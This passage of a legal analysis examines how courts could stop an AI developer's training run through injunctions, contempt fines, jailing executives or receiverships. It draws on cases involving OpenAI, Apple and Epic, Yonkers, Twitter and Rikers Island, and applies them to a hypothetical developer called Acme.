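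The demands about the product are easier to specify and check, since anyone can read an advertisement or ask ChatGPT a question and see whether it answers "I think." But they face a different objection, based on freedom of speech. In the Snapchat case, the judge refused the injunction on the ground that Florida's law restricting minors' social media accounts was probably unconstitutional. An appeals court later let the state enforce that law while litigation continued, so the question remains unsettled. In separate suits over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

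The judge can grant some of the demands and refuse others. An order about minors and advertising, which would not affect OpenAI's model training, seems much more likely than one about development.

### Musk's attempt to undo the restructuring

Musk's dispute with OpenAI was about who should own and run it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk was a member from its founding until he resigned in February 2018, according to an order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). In March 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could pay its investors a limited profit. Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business that enriched them.

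Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on February 29, 2024. He dropped that case in June and sued again in federal court on August 5. On November 29 he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company before trial. He also asked the court to stop several practices that he said harmed competition, including pressing investors not to fund rivals such as xAI.

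Filings on the motion collected by the legal news service Law360 include a statement from the US government and briefs from Delaware's attorney general and Encode, an AI advocacy group. Musk's side had tried to recruit California's attorney general as a fellow plaintiff, and listed him as a defendant when he did not respond.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on March 4, 2025, 95 days after Musk asked for it. She thought it was a close question whether his donations came with an enforceable promise that OpenAI would stay a charity, so he had not shown he would probably win. She offered him an early trial instead.

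OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, but the trial didn't take place until the following spring. By then it was too late for Musk to ask the judge to preserve the old structure, so he had to ask her to unwind the new one and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. That was a much bigger request, because others had already acted on the restructuring, and reversing it would have hurt investors who had done nothing wrong. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on profits.

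On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations gives a plaintiff a fixed number of years to sue, often counted from when he knew or should have known of the wrong. Almost five years had passed between the creation of the for-profit subsidiary and Musk's first lawsuit. The jury's finding was advisory, because a judge decides whether to remove executives or undo a transaction, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. An appeals court would be reluctant to overturn it, because findings about what a person knew and when depend heavily on witness testimony. More than two years after Musk first sued, no court had ruled on whether a judge could remove OpenAI's leadership at his request.

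At the trial, Brockman had to read entries from his diary to the jury. Two weeks after the verdict, Florida quoted the diary in its own complaint to argue that OpenAI's leaders had been planning to make money since 2017. Florida's suit is unlikely to fail for being filed too late, because it concerns a product that OpenAI still sells.

### Requests for less

Cameo, which sells personalized videos from celebrities, objected when OpenAI used the word "cameo" for features of its video generator Sora. In February 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee, who had refused to restrict Anthropic's training on song lyrics, granted Cameo a preliminary injunction (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026)). The order bars OpenAI from using the name, or one confusingly similar, for anything in Sora while the case continues. Trademark law is well settled, and under federal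 statute courts presume irreparable harm once a plaintiff shows it will probably win. OpenAI could also comply simply by choosing another word.

In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to restrict how OpenAI and Altman provided ChatGPT. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated Friday, April 10, gave notice that her lawyers would appear before a judge at 11 a.m. on Monday, April 13. She asked for an immediate temporary restraining order (TRO) and an "order to show cause" (OSC) requiring OpenAI to explain at a later hearing why the restrictions should not last until trial. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, so it could carry out many such restrictions within hours, without stopping work on any model.

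A court can deny a poorly founded request even faster. On March 4, 2026, a man in Vermont asked for an emergency order to prevent OpenAI from altering its language model. The order would have stopped at least some development. The judge denied the request by the next day, according to the Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026).

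## Fines and jail for disobeying an order

If an AI developer ignored a judge's order to stop training a model, the plaintiff would have to go back to court and ask the judge to hold the company in contempt. A company generally has to obey an injunction even while it appeals, unless a court suspends the order, so it can't defend itself by arguing that the judge got the law wrong.

### From violation to sanction

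The imaginary developer Acme had to pause training Model 7 by 6 p.m. on March 3. Suppose that on March 10 the court's monitor finds thousands of chips in Ohio still updating the model. The plaintiff attaches the computer logs to a motion for an order to show cause, which requires Acme to appear on a set date and explain why the judge should not hold it in contempt. Acme files a written response. At the hearing, both sides can present evidence and question witnesses. If the judge finds Acme in contempt, she chooses a sanction and, in a civil case, says what Acme must do to end it.

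The plaintiff must prove civil contempt by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the "more likely than not" of an ordinary lawsuit and the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial. Judge Milan Smith (2025), in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.*, a federal appeals decision about Apple's App Store, described civil contempt as disobeying a "specific and definite order" by failing to take all reasonable steps to comply. The plaintiff does not have to show that Acme meant to disobey, so Acme would still lose if its managers sincerely but unreasonably believed that the order allowed the run. But the Supreme Court held in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that a judge should not find civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct.

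No rule sets a timetable for punishing disobedience of a court order. A judge can schedule a hearing within days if the order is precise and a log shows the violation, but the process can take more than a year if the parties disagree about what the order means or the company holds the evidence.

### Civil or criminal

The same disobedience can lead to civil contempt, criminal contempt or both. In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant willfully disobeyed, and the defendant has a right to a jury if the penalty is serious. Judge Jon Newman of the federal appeals court in New York noted, in a case against the film studio Twentieth Century Fox, that his court had limited criminal contempt fines to $100,000 unless a jury tried the case. That amount would be insignificant to a large AI developer. Judges who want to impose a larger fine quickly therefore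 have a strong reason to use civil contempt, which gives defendants a strong reason to argue that the fine is really criminal.

The leading case on the difference between civil and criminal contempt, *Mine Workers v. Bagwell*, arose from a coal strike. In April 1989 a Virginia court ordered the United Mine Workers to stop, among other things, blocking mine entrances, throwing objects at employees and leaving tire-damaging spikes on roads. According to Justice Blackmun's opinion (1994), the judge found 72 violations at a first hearing and fined the union $642,000. The judge then set fines of $100,000 for each future violent violation and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. Over seven more hearings the court found more than 400 violations, and the fines passed $64 million. About $12 million of that was to go to the mining companies and about $52 million to the state and two counties.

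The union and the companies then settled and asked the judge to drop the fines. He canceled the companies' share but ruled that the union still owed the public $52 million, and he appointed a lawyer named John Bagwell to collect it. He regarded the fines as civil because he had announced them in advance and the union could have avoided them all by obeying.

The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the $52 million in fines was criminal and that the union had been entitled to a jury trial. Criminal laws also announce their penalties in advance, and anyone can avoid them by obeying. The union owed a fixed sum for each violation, and nothing it did afterwards could reduce that sum. The judge had written a code of conduct, policed it for months across much of the state, and imposed huge penalties without a jury, although he had required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Scalia, who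 agreed with the decision, was uneasy about one person making a rule, deciding who had broken it and setting the punishment.

Blackmun contrasted these fines with a daily fine for failing to do what a court ordered, which stops growing once the defendant obeys. He conceded that the two kinds are hard to tell apart. A judge can phrase the same command as "Do not strike" or "Continue working," and the wording should not decide whether the defendant gets a jury.

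In Acme's case, a fine of $1 million for each day that Model 7 keeps training looks civil, because the company can end it at any time by stopping one identifiable run. Scalia thought that even historically, courts could jail someone until they stopped a continuing act. A fine of $50 million for each forbidden run that Acme starts looks much more like the coal case, because the company can't undo a finished run. The Acme order also has six paragraphs, some of which would govern the company's conduct for months. A careful plaintiff would therefore tie the daily fine to the one paragraph Acme is currently breaking and leave completed violations to a prosecutor.

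The Court left judges free to award compensation of any size for contempt in civil proceedings. That helps a competitor who has lost sales, but it is less useful to a state attorney general trying to prevent a catastrophe, who usually hasn't lost any money yet.

### The arithmetic of daily fines

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, and the leading developers have grown since, so the fine would cost such a company less than 2 percent of its revenue. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 AI chips cost $4.8 million a day, so the fine would add only about a fifth to the cost of a training run using them. A developer that thought the finished model would put it ahead of its rivals might pay the fine rather than obey the order.

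Judges can get around this by doubling the fine every day. If the first day's fine is *F*, the total after *n* days is *F* × (2ⁿ − 1). Starting from $1 million:

| Days of disobedience | Total at a flat $1 million a day | Total if the daily fine doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $31 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $1.02 billion |
| 15 | $15 million | $32.8 billion |
| 20 | $20 million | $1.05 trillion |

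On this schedule, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would owe more than a year's sales by the fifteenth day. The starting amount matters little, because halving it delays everything by only a day.

In 1985 a federal court found the city of Yonkers, New York, liable for intentionally segregating its housing, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spallone v. United States* (1990). The city agreed to a plan for new housing, but its council refused to pass the necessary law. In July 1988 the judge gave the council until August 1, after which the city would owe $100 for the first day and the fine would double each day until the council acted. In an earlier ruling on the same dispute, the Supreme Court noted that the total fine would pass $10,000 by day 7, $1 million by day 14 and $200 million by day 21.

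Higher courts interrupted the schedule while they considered appeals, and one of them capped the fine at $1 million a day. The council gave in on September 9, when the daily fine was approaching that cap and the city was preparing to lay off hundreds of workers.

The judge had also fined the council members who voted no $500 a day each and threatened them with jail. The Supreme Court later ruled that he should have tried fining the city alone first (Pollitt 1990, *Legislative Immunity and City Councils*). Part of its reasoning was that elected legislators should vote in their constituents' interests, not to protect their own money. Corporate officers can't claim that protection. But the Court also relied on the general principle that a judge should use the least power adequate to the purpose, and an executive's lawyers would certainly cite it if a judge ordered jail before trying a lesser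 penalty.

In January 2023, federal prosecutors served Twitter with a search warrant for data from Donald Trump's account, along with an order not to tell anyone about it. Twitter objected to the secrecy order and withheld the data. Judge Beryl Howell gave it until 5 p.m. on February 7 to comply, after which it would owe $50,000 for the first day, with the fine doubling each day. She adopted the government's proposed schedule and pointed out that Elon Musk had paid more than $40 billion for the company and was worth more than $180 billion (Los Angeles Times, 2023). Twitter finished handing over the data three days late and owed $350,000 ($50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000).

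The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the contempt finding and the fine (*In re Sealed Case*, D.C. Cir. 2023). Twitter complained, correctly, that the fine would have exceeded the world's gross domestic product after about a month. The judges called the schedule "highly coercive," according to Law & Crime, but noted that Twitter had appeared to consent to it. A company that objected at once might persuade a court to impose a cap, as happened in Yonkers. In a 1947 case, also about the United Mine Workers, the Supreme Court told judges setting coercive fines to consider both the defendant's resources and the harm that continued disobedience would cause.

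Neither Yonkers nor Twitter had much to gain by disobeying. Twitter wanted to make a point about secrecy, and its fine grew with each day of delay. A developer a few weeks from finishing a model that it expects to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have a stronger reason to refuse. Doubling a fine also stops adding pressure once the total exceeds everything the company owns, because nobody can collect the rest. The judge would then need another penalty or remedy, such as jailing the managers or appointing a receiver to replace them.

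### Apple's compliance on paper

Most large companies are more likely to do something they can describe as compliance than to openly disobey a judge. Apple took this approach after losing part of an antitrust case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite.

Apple takes up to 30 percent of what iPhone users pay for digital goods inside apps, and it used to forbid app developers to direct users to other ways of paying. On September 10, 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over Musk's case against OpenAI, ordered Apple to stop prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that direct users to them. An appeals court put the order on hold during the appeal, and it took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

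Apple then allowed the links but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made through them. Its own analysis showed that developers who used the links would lose money, because processing a payment elsewhere would cost them more than the 3 percent they saved. Apple also required each "button" to have the same background as the page, so it didn't look like a button. Users who tapped a link saw a warning that they were about to visit an "external website," a phrase Apple chose because it "sounds scary," according to Smith.

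Two months later, Epic asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enforce the injunction. She held a six-day hearing in May 2024 and began to suspect that Apple had invented its reasons for the commission after deciding on it. She ordered Apple to hand over all its documents about that decision. Apple claimed that many were confidential communications with its lawyers, but it withdrew or lost most of those claims. The hearing resumed for three days in February 2025. On April 30, 2025, she held Apple in civil contempt, more than three and a half years after she issued the injunction and 15 months after it took effect.

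"This is an injunction, not a negotiation," she wrote, as Courthouse News reported. Her main sanction was a stricter order that barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases outside an app and removed most of its control over what the links looked like. A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Finds Willful Violation Of Injunction By Apple* (2025), a law firm's summary of the ruling, adds that she found a senior Apple executive had submitted false testimony. She referred Apple and one of its officers to federal prosecutors for a criminal contempt investigation, but took no position on whether they should bring charges, writing that the decision was entirely the US attorney's.

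In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding and most of the new restrictions, but reversed the ban on commissions. Smith applied the *Bagwell* decision. The original injunction barred only commissions so high that nobody would use the links, while the new ban was permanent and covered even a reasonable fee. Apple could not end the ban by complying, which made it closer to a criminal punishment. The trial judge could instead have banned commissions only until she approved a reasonable one that Apple had proposed and supported with an independent analysis.

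A judge dealing with Acme could make the same mistake. If Acme breaks the order about Model 7 and the judge bans it from ever training another model, an appeals court may call the ban punishment. A ban that ends when Acme proves it has stopped the run and given the monitor full access would be safer on appeal.

The stricter order had an immediate practical advantage, because Apple could argue for years about whether a commission was prohibitive but not about whether it was charging one. In April 2026, almost a year after the contempt ruling, developers could still link to other payment options without paying Apple a fee, according to reports collected in Michael Tsai's blog post *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee* (2026).

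Apple is still fighting the contempt finding. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction, and it will hear arguments on January 11, 2027, according to the docket in *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Apple's lawyers, Ray, Harris and colleagues (2026), point out that the injunction did not mention commissions. They argue that people deserve explicit notice of what a court has forbidden before it penalizes them, and that several other appeals courts already require an order to bar the precise conduct "clearly and unambiguously."

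Epic replies that Apple's rule would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole," according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. The appeals court also worried that a company could invent a scheme that the order did not mention, wait for the judge to ban it, and then invent another. The federal government supports neither side but rejects the "spirit" standard in its brief, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026).

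Apple could win on the standard and still be in contempt. Smith read "prohibit" to include severely hindering, which would make the 27 percent commission a violation of the order's text. He also found that the invisible buttons violated the injunction's wording. But a ruling for Apple would make it harder to restrain an AI developer. Suppose Acme stops training Model 7 and uses the partly trained model to generate training data for a "new" Model 8, in runs just below the order's limit. A judge who can consider the order's purpose might punish that at once. Under Apple's rule, the plaintiff would probably have to get the order amended first, and Acme could keep the results in the meantime.

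More than five years after the injunction, Apple and Epic are also still arguing in the trial court over what commission Apple may charge. Justice Kagan paused the proceedings there for about a day in August 2026, then refused a longer pause. Apple proposed a 15 percent commission the same day, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. In November Epic accused Apple of withholding 122,000 documents about how it set its proposed rates and asked for daily fines, Tsai notes. A judge then gave Apple until December 8 to produce a sample of 3,200 documents, according to Levytam (2026), *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games*.

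Twitter's case took only weeks because the order required it to hand over particular data, and it was easy to check whether it had. Compliance with an order to stop a named training run would be similarly easy to check, provided the court can see the logs.

### Jailing the people in charge

Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fines, and a chief executive may not mind spending their money, but an executive who is jailed serves the time personally. The Supreme Court explained in *Wilson v. United States* (1911) that a command to a corporation is in effect a command to the people responsible for running it. Officers who know about the command and prevent compliance, or fail to do what they can to bring it about, are in contempt along with the company.

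The judge still needs evidence against each person. The case against a chief executive who told engineers to keep the chips running is easy. A finance director who had no say, or a research director who tried to stop the run and was overruled, should not go to jail.

If a judge jailed Acme's chief executive for civil contempt, the executive could go home on the day the run stopped. Courts require a jury trial for criminal contempt if the sentence is longer than six months.

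Prosecuting criminal contempt is slow even without a jury. In July 2019 a federal judge in New York charged Steven Donziger, a lawyer who had spent years suing the oil company Chevron, with criminal contempt for disobeying orders that included handing over his electronic devices. Prosecutors declined the case, so the judge appointed private lawyers to bring it. Another judge convicted Donziger without a jury and sentenced him to six months in jail in October 2021, more than two years after the charges and long after an AI training run would have ended.

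A person jailed for civil contempt can object that he is unable to comply, but he has to offer evidence. If the objection is true, a judge must release him, because jail can't coerce someone to do what he can't do. A company can almost always stop a run in its own data center, but it may well be unable to get back model weights it has already posted online. An officer who deliberately made compliance impossible gets less sympathy and could face criminal contempt, but punishing him would not bring the weights back.

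Judges also have to release a prisoner once there is no realistic chance that more jail will make him obey. In practice they can wait a very long time before reaching that conclusion, as happened with the financial adviser Martin Armstrong. In 1999 federal regulators accused him of defrauding Japanese investors through his company, Princeton Economics. A judge ordered him to hand company property to a receiver, including gold bars, rare coins and antiquities worth about $15 million. Armstrong said he did not have the property. The judge did not believe him and jailed him in January 2000.

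Armstrong stayed in jail for seven years. He argued that a federal law limiting the jailing of uncooperative witnesses to 18 months should apply to him. In 2006 an appeals court disagreed, because he was jailed for withholding property and not just information. It also held that the passage of time did not by itself prove that jail could no longer pressure him to comply. But it sent the case to a different judge, who ended the confinement for contempt in April 2007, although Armstrong had still not handed over the missing property. He then began a five-year sentence for the fraud he had pleaded guilty to.

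Armstrong may have been telling the truth, in which case we can learn little about willpower from his jailing. If he was lying, he spent seven years in jail rather than surrender $15 million. Either way, jailing him did not get the court what it wanted. A chief executive who believed his company was about to build the most important technology in history might be at least as stubborn, and would need to hold out only until the training run finished.

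A chief executive who defied an injunction against a large training run would depend on other people more than Armstrong did. One man can keep the location of some gold bars to himself, but a training run needs electricity, a building and people to repair it when it breaks. Every employee who knows about the injunction risks contempt by helping to violate it, and most of them would have much less to gain than the chief executive. I think he is more likely to choose jail than several hundred engineers are.

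### Managers out of reach

Jail is not much of a threat to managers who stay in another country. Brazil's Supreme Court faced this problem in 2024 with Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking Brazil's democratic institutions. X refused, and he fined it. On August 17 the company announced that it was closing its office in Brazil, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative there. After the closure, X had nobody in the country whom he could jail.

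Moraes gave X 24 hours on August 28 to name a new representative. When it did not, he ordered a national block on August 30, and Brazil's internet providers began cutting off access within hours. He also set a daily fine of 50,000 reais (then about $9,000) for anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the block. To secure payment of X's fines, he froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Musk's rocket company SpaceX. On September 13 he had banks transfer about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) from the two companies' accounts to the government.

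The following week X became available again to some Brazilians after it changed how it routed its traffic. Moraes responded with a new fine of 5 million reais a day. By September 21 X had named a legal representative and told the court that it was blocking the accounts. It also paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to about $5 million. Moraes then lifted the block on October 8, 39 days after he ordered it.

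The fines were trivial for a man as rich as Musk, but the block mattered because X had more than 20 million users in Brazil and some were moving to competitors.

An American judge could not easily do the same. Taking Starlink's money for X's fines would normally require proof that the two companies were not really separate, and an order to every internet provider in the country would run into the limits on binding people outside the case and the constitutional protection of free speech. But an American judge would rarely need to go that far against OpenAI or Anthropic, because their leaders live in California. Courts in other countries are more likely to find an AI developer's managers out of reach. They could block its chatbot, as Brazil did with X, and the developer would lose customers, but it would still be able to train its next model on its chips in Texas.

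## Receivers and custodians: putting an outsider in charge

If fines and jail do not make the managers give in, a judge can sometimes appoint a receiver to run the company instead.

### What a receivership order contains

American Tax Service, a company with offices in Las Vegas and Los Angeles, sold help with tax debts. In October 2025 the FTC and the state of Nevada accused it of mailing people threatening letters that looked like government notices, and then charging them for help that never came. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order with Asset Freeze* (2025) put Stephen Donell, a professional receiver, in control of the business. It authorized him to:

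- remove any director, officer, employee, lawyer or agent from the company's affairs;
- take all its assets and records, wherever they were;
- change its passwords, locks and alarm codes, disconnect its offices from the internet, and make anyone he found there leave;
- hire technical specialists, cancel contracts and sue on the company's behalf;
- suspend the business if he thought it could not continue "legally and profitably."

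The owners had to hand over every key and password and could no longer do any of the company's business. They had to switch off any company computers they kept at home and leave them off until they had given them to the receiver. Banks had to freeze the company's accounts. If Donell met resistance, US marshals could use "any necessary and reasonable force."

Firms that stored the company's data, including cloud companies, had to preserve it. If a court issued the same order against an AI developer, a cloud company storing the developer's model weights could not delete them or give them to anyone else without the court's permission. Preserving files does not stop a training run, so the receiver would still have to halt it, either by instructing the developer's staff or by acting as the cloud company's customer and telling it to shut the computers down.

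Donell had to post a $25,000 bond, give the court an account of the company's finances, and get the court's approval before paying himself. This supervision can last for years. *Receiver's Tenth Quarterly Report* (Box, 2026) shows that Box was still selling land and startup shares for a group of investment companies that a Texas court had placed under his control in March 2024.

### Grounds for appointing a receiver

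Judges usually appoint receivers because managers have committed fraud, are wasting or hiding assets, or have defied earlier orders, or because a company is insolvent or its owners are deadlocked.

Courts call the remedy extraordinary because it takes a business away from its owners, often before a trial has established that they did anything wrong. It is also expensive, since the company normally pays the receiver and the receiver's lawyers. News of the appointment can frighten off customers and lenders. A judge will therefore ask whether an injunction, an asset freeze or a monitor would be enough.

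### Control within days

The FTC and Nevada sued American Tax Service on October 6, 2025, and asked the same day for a temporary restraining order (TRO), an asset freeze and a receiver. The judge granted all three the next day without notifying the company. On October 10, four days after the filing, the receiver and government staff entered both offices, redirected the phone lines and sent the telemarketers home, according to the FTC's *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Memorandum in Support of a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

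The company did not know about the case for the first three of those days. On October 9, two days after the judge signed the order, it had nearly 80,000 more letters printed and mailed. A secret order against an AI developer would likewise not affect a training run until somebody delivered it.

The FTC could move this fast because it had gathered much of its evidence before filing. Its first filing included more than 400 exhibits, among them a former employee's declaration and transcripts of undercover calls. On November 20 the court replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction and kept Donell in place, according to a press release from his firm, FedReceiver (2026).

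The freeze also made it hard for the owners to fight back, because it tied up about $10.5 million, including their personal money. They asked for $101,875 a month for living expenses and lawyers, but the government had agreed to release only $5,000 to each of them, according to the FTC's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to the Individual Defendants' Emergency Motion* (2025). The FTC says they later agreed to give up more than $8 million in cash and accept a ban from the industry in a settlement. A judge would hesitate to freeze a large AI developer's accounts so completely, because the company could not pay for staff or electricity and might collapse before anyone had proved anything.

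Private plaintiffs can be nearly as fast if the evidence is already public. On February 25, 2026, an investor named Mehal Patel sued Goliath Ventures, a Florida company that claimed to invest in cryptocurrency. Two days later Patel asked for a receiver without notice to the company. On March 3, six days after the suit began, a state judge put Michael Budwick, a Miami lawyer, in charge of the business (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Court Orders Receiver in Goliath Crypto Ponzi Cases* (2026)).

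Federal prosecutors had made this much easier by charging Goliath's founder, Christopher Delgado, on February 20 with running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Delgado pleaded guilty in June. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026) puts the amount raised at $425 million or more.

Budwick had all of Delgado's legal authority over the company, but prosecutors had seized its records and bank accounts before he was appointed. In *Receiver's Motion (1) to Excuse Compliance with 11 U.S.C. § 543*, Budwick (2026) told a bankruptcy court 16 days after he took over that prosecutors had still not agreed to give him a copy of the records. Meanwhile, he was collecting documents from banks and accountants.

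Nevada's regulator of financial institutions used a different route against Fortress Trust, a financial technology company that handled cryptocurrency. It petitioned for a receiver on October 28, 2025, and got one on November 7. The Clark County District Court's *Order Granting Petition for Appointment of Receiver and Other Permanent Relief* (2025) covers software, passwords, cloud storage accounts and the company's API, the interface through which other programs use its systems. Judges therefore have a model for an order over a business that consists largely of computer files. But the company's lawyer approved the wording, so the regulator met little resistance. The regulator also relied on a Nevada statute that provides for receivers for trust companies. A legislature could write a similar power into a law on AI.

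### Why displaced managers could not escape into bankruptcy

A manager who loses control of a company to a receiver may try to regain it by filing for bankruptcy on the company's behalf, because a bankrupt company's managers normally stay in charge as the debtor in possession. Fawn Weaver, chief executive of the Tennessee whiskey maker Uncle Nearest, tried this in March 2026.

Farm Credit Mid-America, a lender, sued the company on July 28, 2025, after the company borrowed over $20 million more than its loan terms allowed. The company had already acknowledged in writing that it was in default. The judge ruled on August 14 that the company needed a receiver and appointed one on August 22, which was 25 days after the suit began.

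On March 17, 2026, Weaver filed bankruptcy petitions for Uncle Nearest and its affiliates. The receiver asked the bankruptcy court to dismiss them that same day, and the court did so on March 19, according to DLA Piper's *Receivership Order precludes whiskey maker's effort to obtain bankruptcy relief* (2026). The August order had given the receiver all the powers of the company's officers and directors, including the power to decide on bankruptcy, so Weaver had no authority to file.

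The bankruptcy court accepted that a more ordinary receivership order, one that only appoints a receiver and forbids interference, might have left Weaver free to file for bankruptcy. It also warned that an order prohibiting bankruptcy altogether might conflict with federal law. A plaintiff seeking a receiver over an AI developer should therefore ask the judge to explicitly transfer the power to file to the receiver, as the Florida judge did for Goliath. Budwick used that power to put Goliath into bankruptcy 13 days after his appointment. He then asked the bankruptcy court to leave him in control or, failing that, to appoint a chapter 11 trustee.

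### TransPerfect: four years to separate two owners

Courts move much more slowly when a company is healthy and its managers resist. TransPerfect, a Delaware corporation that sells translation services, was highly profitable and had more than 3,500 employees. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, ran it together and were its only two directors. Each controlled half the shares, counting one share owned by Shawe's mother as his. By 2014 they could not agree on hiring, acquisitions or even their own expenses, and Shawe was secretly reading Elting's email.

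In May 2014, Elting asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate disputes, to appoint a custodian. That December the court refused to appoint a temporary one because she had not shown an urgent need and trial was only months away, according to *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, a summary by Potter Anderson, a law firm that represented her. After a six-day trial, the judge appointed a custodian on August 13, 2015, to serve as a third director and sell the company.

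The judge considered leaving the custodian on the board indefinitely to break ties, but Elting and Shawe were young enough to keep fighting for decades, and he did not want the court to supervise the company for that long. *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court ruling that upheld his decision, recounts that he chose a sale "only as a last resort and with extreme caution." A plaintiff who wanted an outsider to run an AI developer until its technology was safe would face the same reluctance, because nobody could tell the judge how long that would take.

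Shawe fought the sale and sued Elting, her husband and the custodian, among others, but he also won the auction and kept the company. In his opinion approving the sale, Chancellor Andre Bouchard valued Elting's share at about $287 million after tax. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sale on May 3, 2018, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*, almost four years after Elting first went to court.

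Some lawyers thought the courts went too far by ordering a sale, even for a deadlock this bad, because a custodian is supposed to keep a company going. The ruling prompted a bill to restrict such sales (Cole Schotz's *Delaware Court Orders Sale of Solvent Company's Stock Despite Shareholder Objections*). A law review note, *Shawe v. Elting* (2018), argues that the judges read the statute's requirement of irreparable harm too broadly.

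### Rikers Island: a decade of disobeyed orders

New York City lost control of much of the management of its Rikers Island jails because it kept failing to obey a federal court. The jails were not short of money, and nobody disputed who owned them.

In October 2015 the city settled a lawsuit over guards' violence against prisoners. It agreed to a court order that required reforms and an independent monitor, but violence got worse. Judge Laura Taylor Swain issued further orders from 2020 onward, and in June 2022 she approved an "action plan" that the city had helped write. In November 2023 the prisoners' lawyers and the US attorney in Manhattan asked her to hold the city in contempt and appoint a receiver.

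On November 27, 2024, Swain found the city in contempt of 18 provisions of her orders. On May 13, 2025, she decided to appoint an outsider, called a "remediation manager," with broad powers over the jails. She chose Nicholas Deml, a former head of Vermont's prisons, in January 2026. That was more than ten years after the first order and 26 months after the request for a receiver.

Swain had reasons for patience that would not apply to a private company. Federal judges are reluctant to displace elected officials, and a federal statute on prison lawsuits requires the least intrusive remedy that will work. But a judge would probably follow the same sequence with an AI developer as she did, starting with a clear order and a monitor, then finding contempt, and replacing the managers only after milder measures had failed.

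### Grounds against a solvent AI developer

Suppose the imaginary developer Acme is a Delaware corporation, like OpenAI and Anthropic. It can pay its bills, its directors agree with one another, and it is training a model that many experts consider dangerous. Nobody has yet obtained a court order against it.

Section 226 of Delaware's corporation law, which Elting used, would not help. Only a shareholder can ask for a custodian under it, and the shareholder must show that the shareholders cannot elect directors, that a split among the directors threatens the business with irreparable injury, or that the company has abandoned its business. Acme's directors are united, and the company is doing more business than ever.

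Section 291 lets a creditor or shareholder ask for a receiver over an insolvent company. An AI developer can lose billions of dollars a year and stay solvent if investors keep funding it. It might become insolvent if a doubling contempt fine grew to exceed its assets, but by then it would already be defying a court.

Section 284 comes closest to addressing harm to the public. It lets Delaware's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers, and the court can then appoint a receiver to wind the company up. Delaware judges have reserved revocation for serious and sustained misconduct, such as repeated fraud or crime, so one reckless but lawful training run would not qualify. Revocation could also backfire, because winding up a company usually means selling its assets, and the most eager buyers for Acme's chips and model weights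 would be other AI developers.

The Court of Chancery can also appoint a receiver over a solvent company without relying on any of these sections, if fraud or gross mismanagement puts the company in imminent danger of great loss. But that power is meant to protect the company and its shareholders, not to protect the public from a dangerous model that might be profitable. Many AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against profit. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce that duty, because only shareholders who meet a minimum, usually 2 percent of the shares, can do so.

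Federal agencies would also have trouble, because they usually justify a receiver by the need to preserve money for victims. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC cannot recover money under the provision it normally uses to seek injunctions. In its case against American Tax Service, the FTC could also rely on rules that do allow refunds, such as its ban on impersonating the government. If Acme had lied to investors about its safety testing, the SEC could ask for a receiver, but the judge might well decide that an order to stop lying was enough.

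So if Acme is solvent, its owners are not deadlocked, and it has not committed fraud or defied a court, an American court has no established ground for putting a receiver in charge of it, however dangerous its model is. Dutch law is more flexible, as an Amsterdam court showed in 2025 when it suspended the head of the chipmaker Nexperia.

If Acme defied a court order to pause Model 7, the plaintiff who won the order could show the judge that Acme was still training the model despite a daily fine, and that only a new manager would stop the training. The judge could then appoint a receiver with only the powers needed to carry out the order. This is probably the most realistic way to put an outsider in charge of a solvent developer, but the plaintiff must first win an injunction, and an injunction that halts training is hard to win.

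### The charity that controls OpenAI

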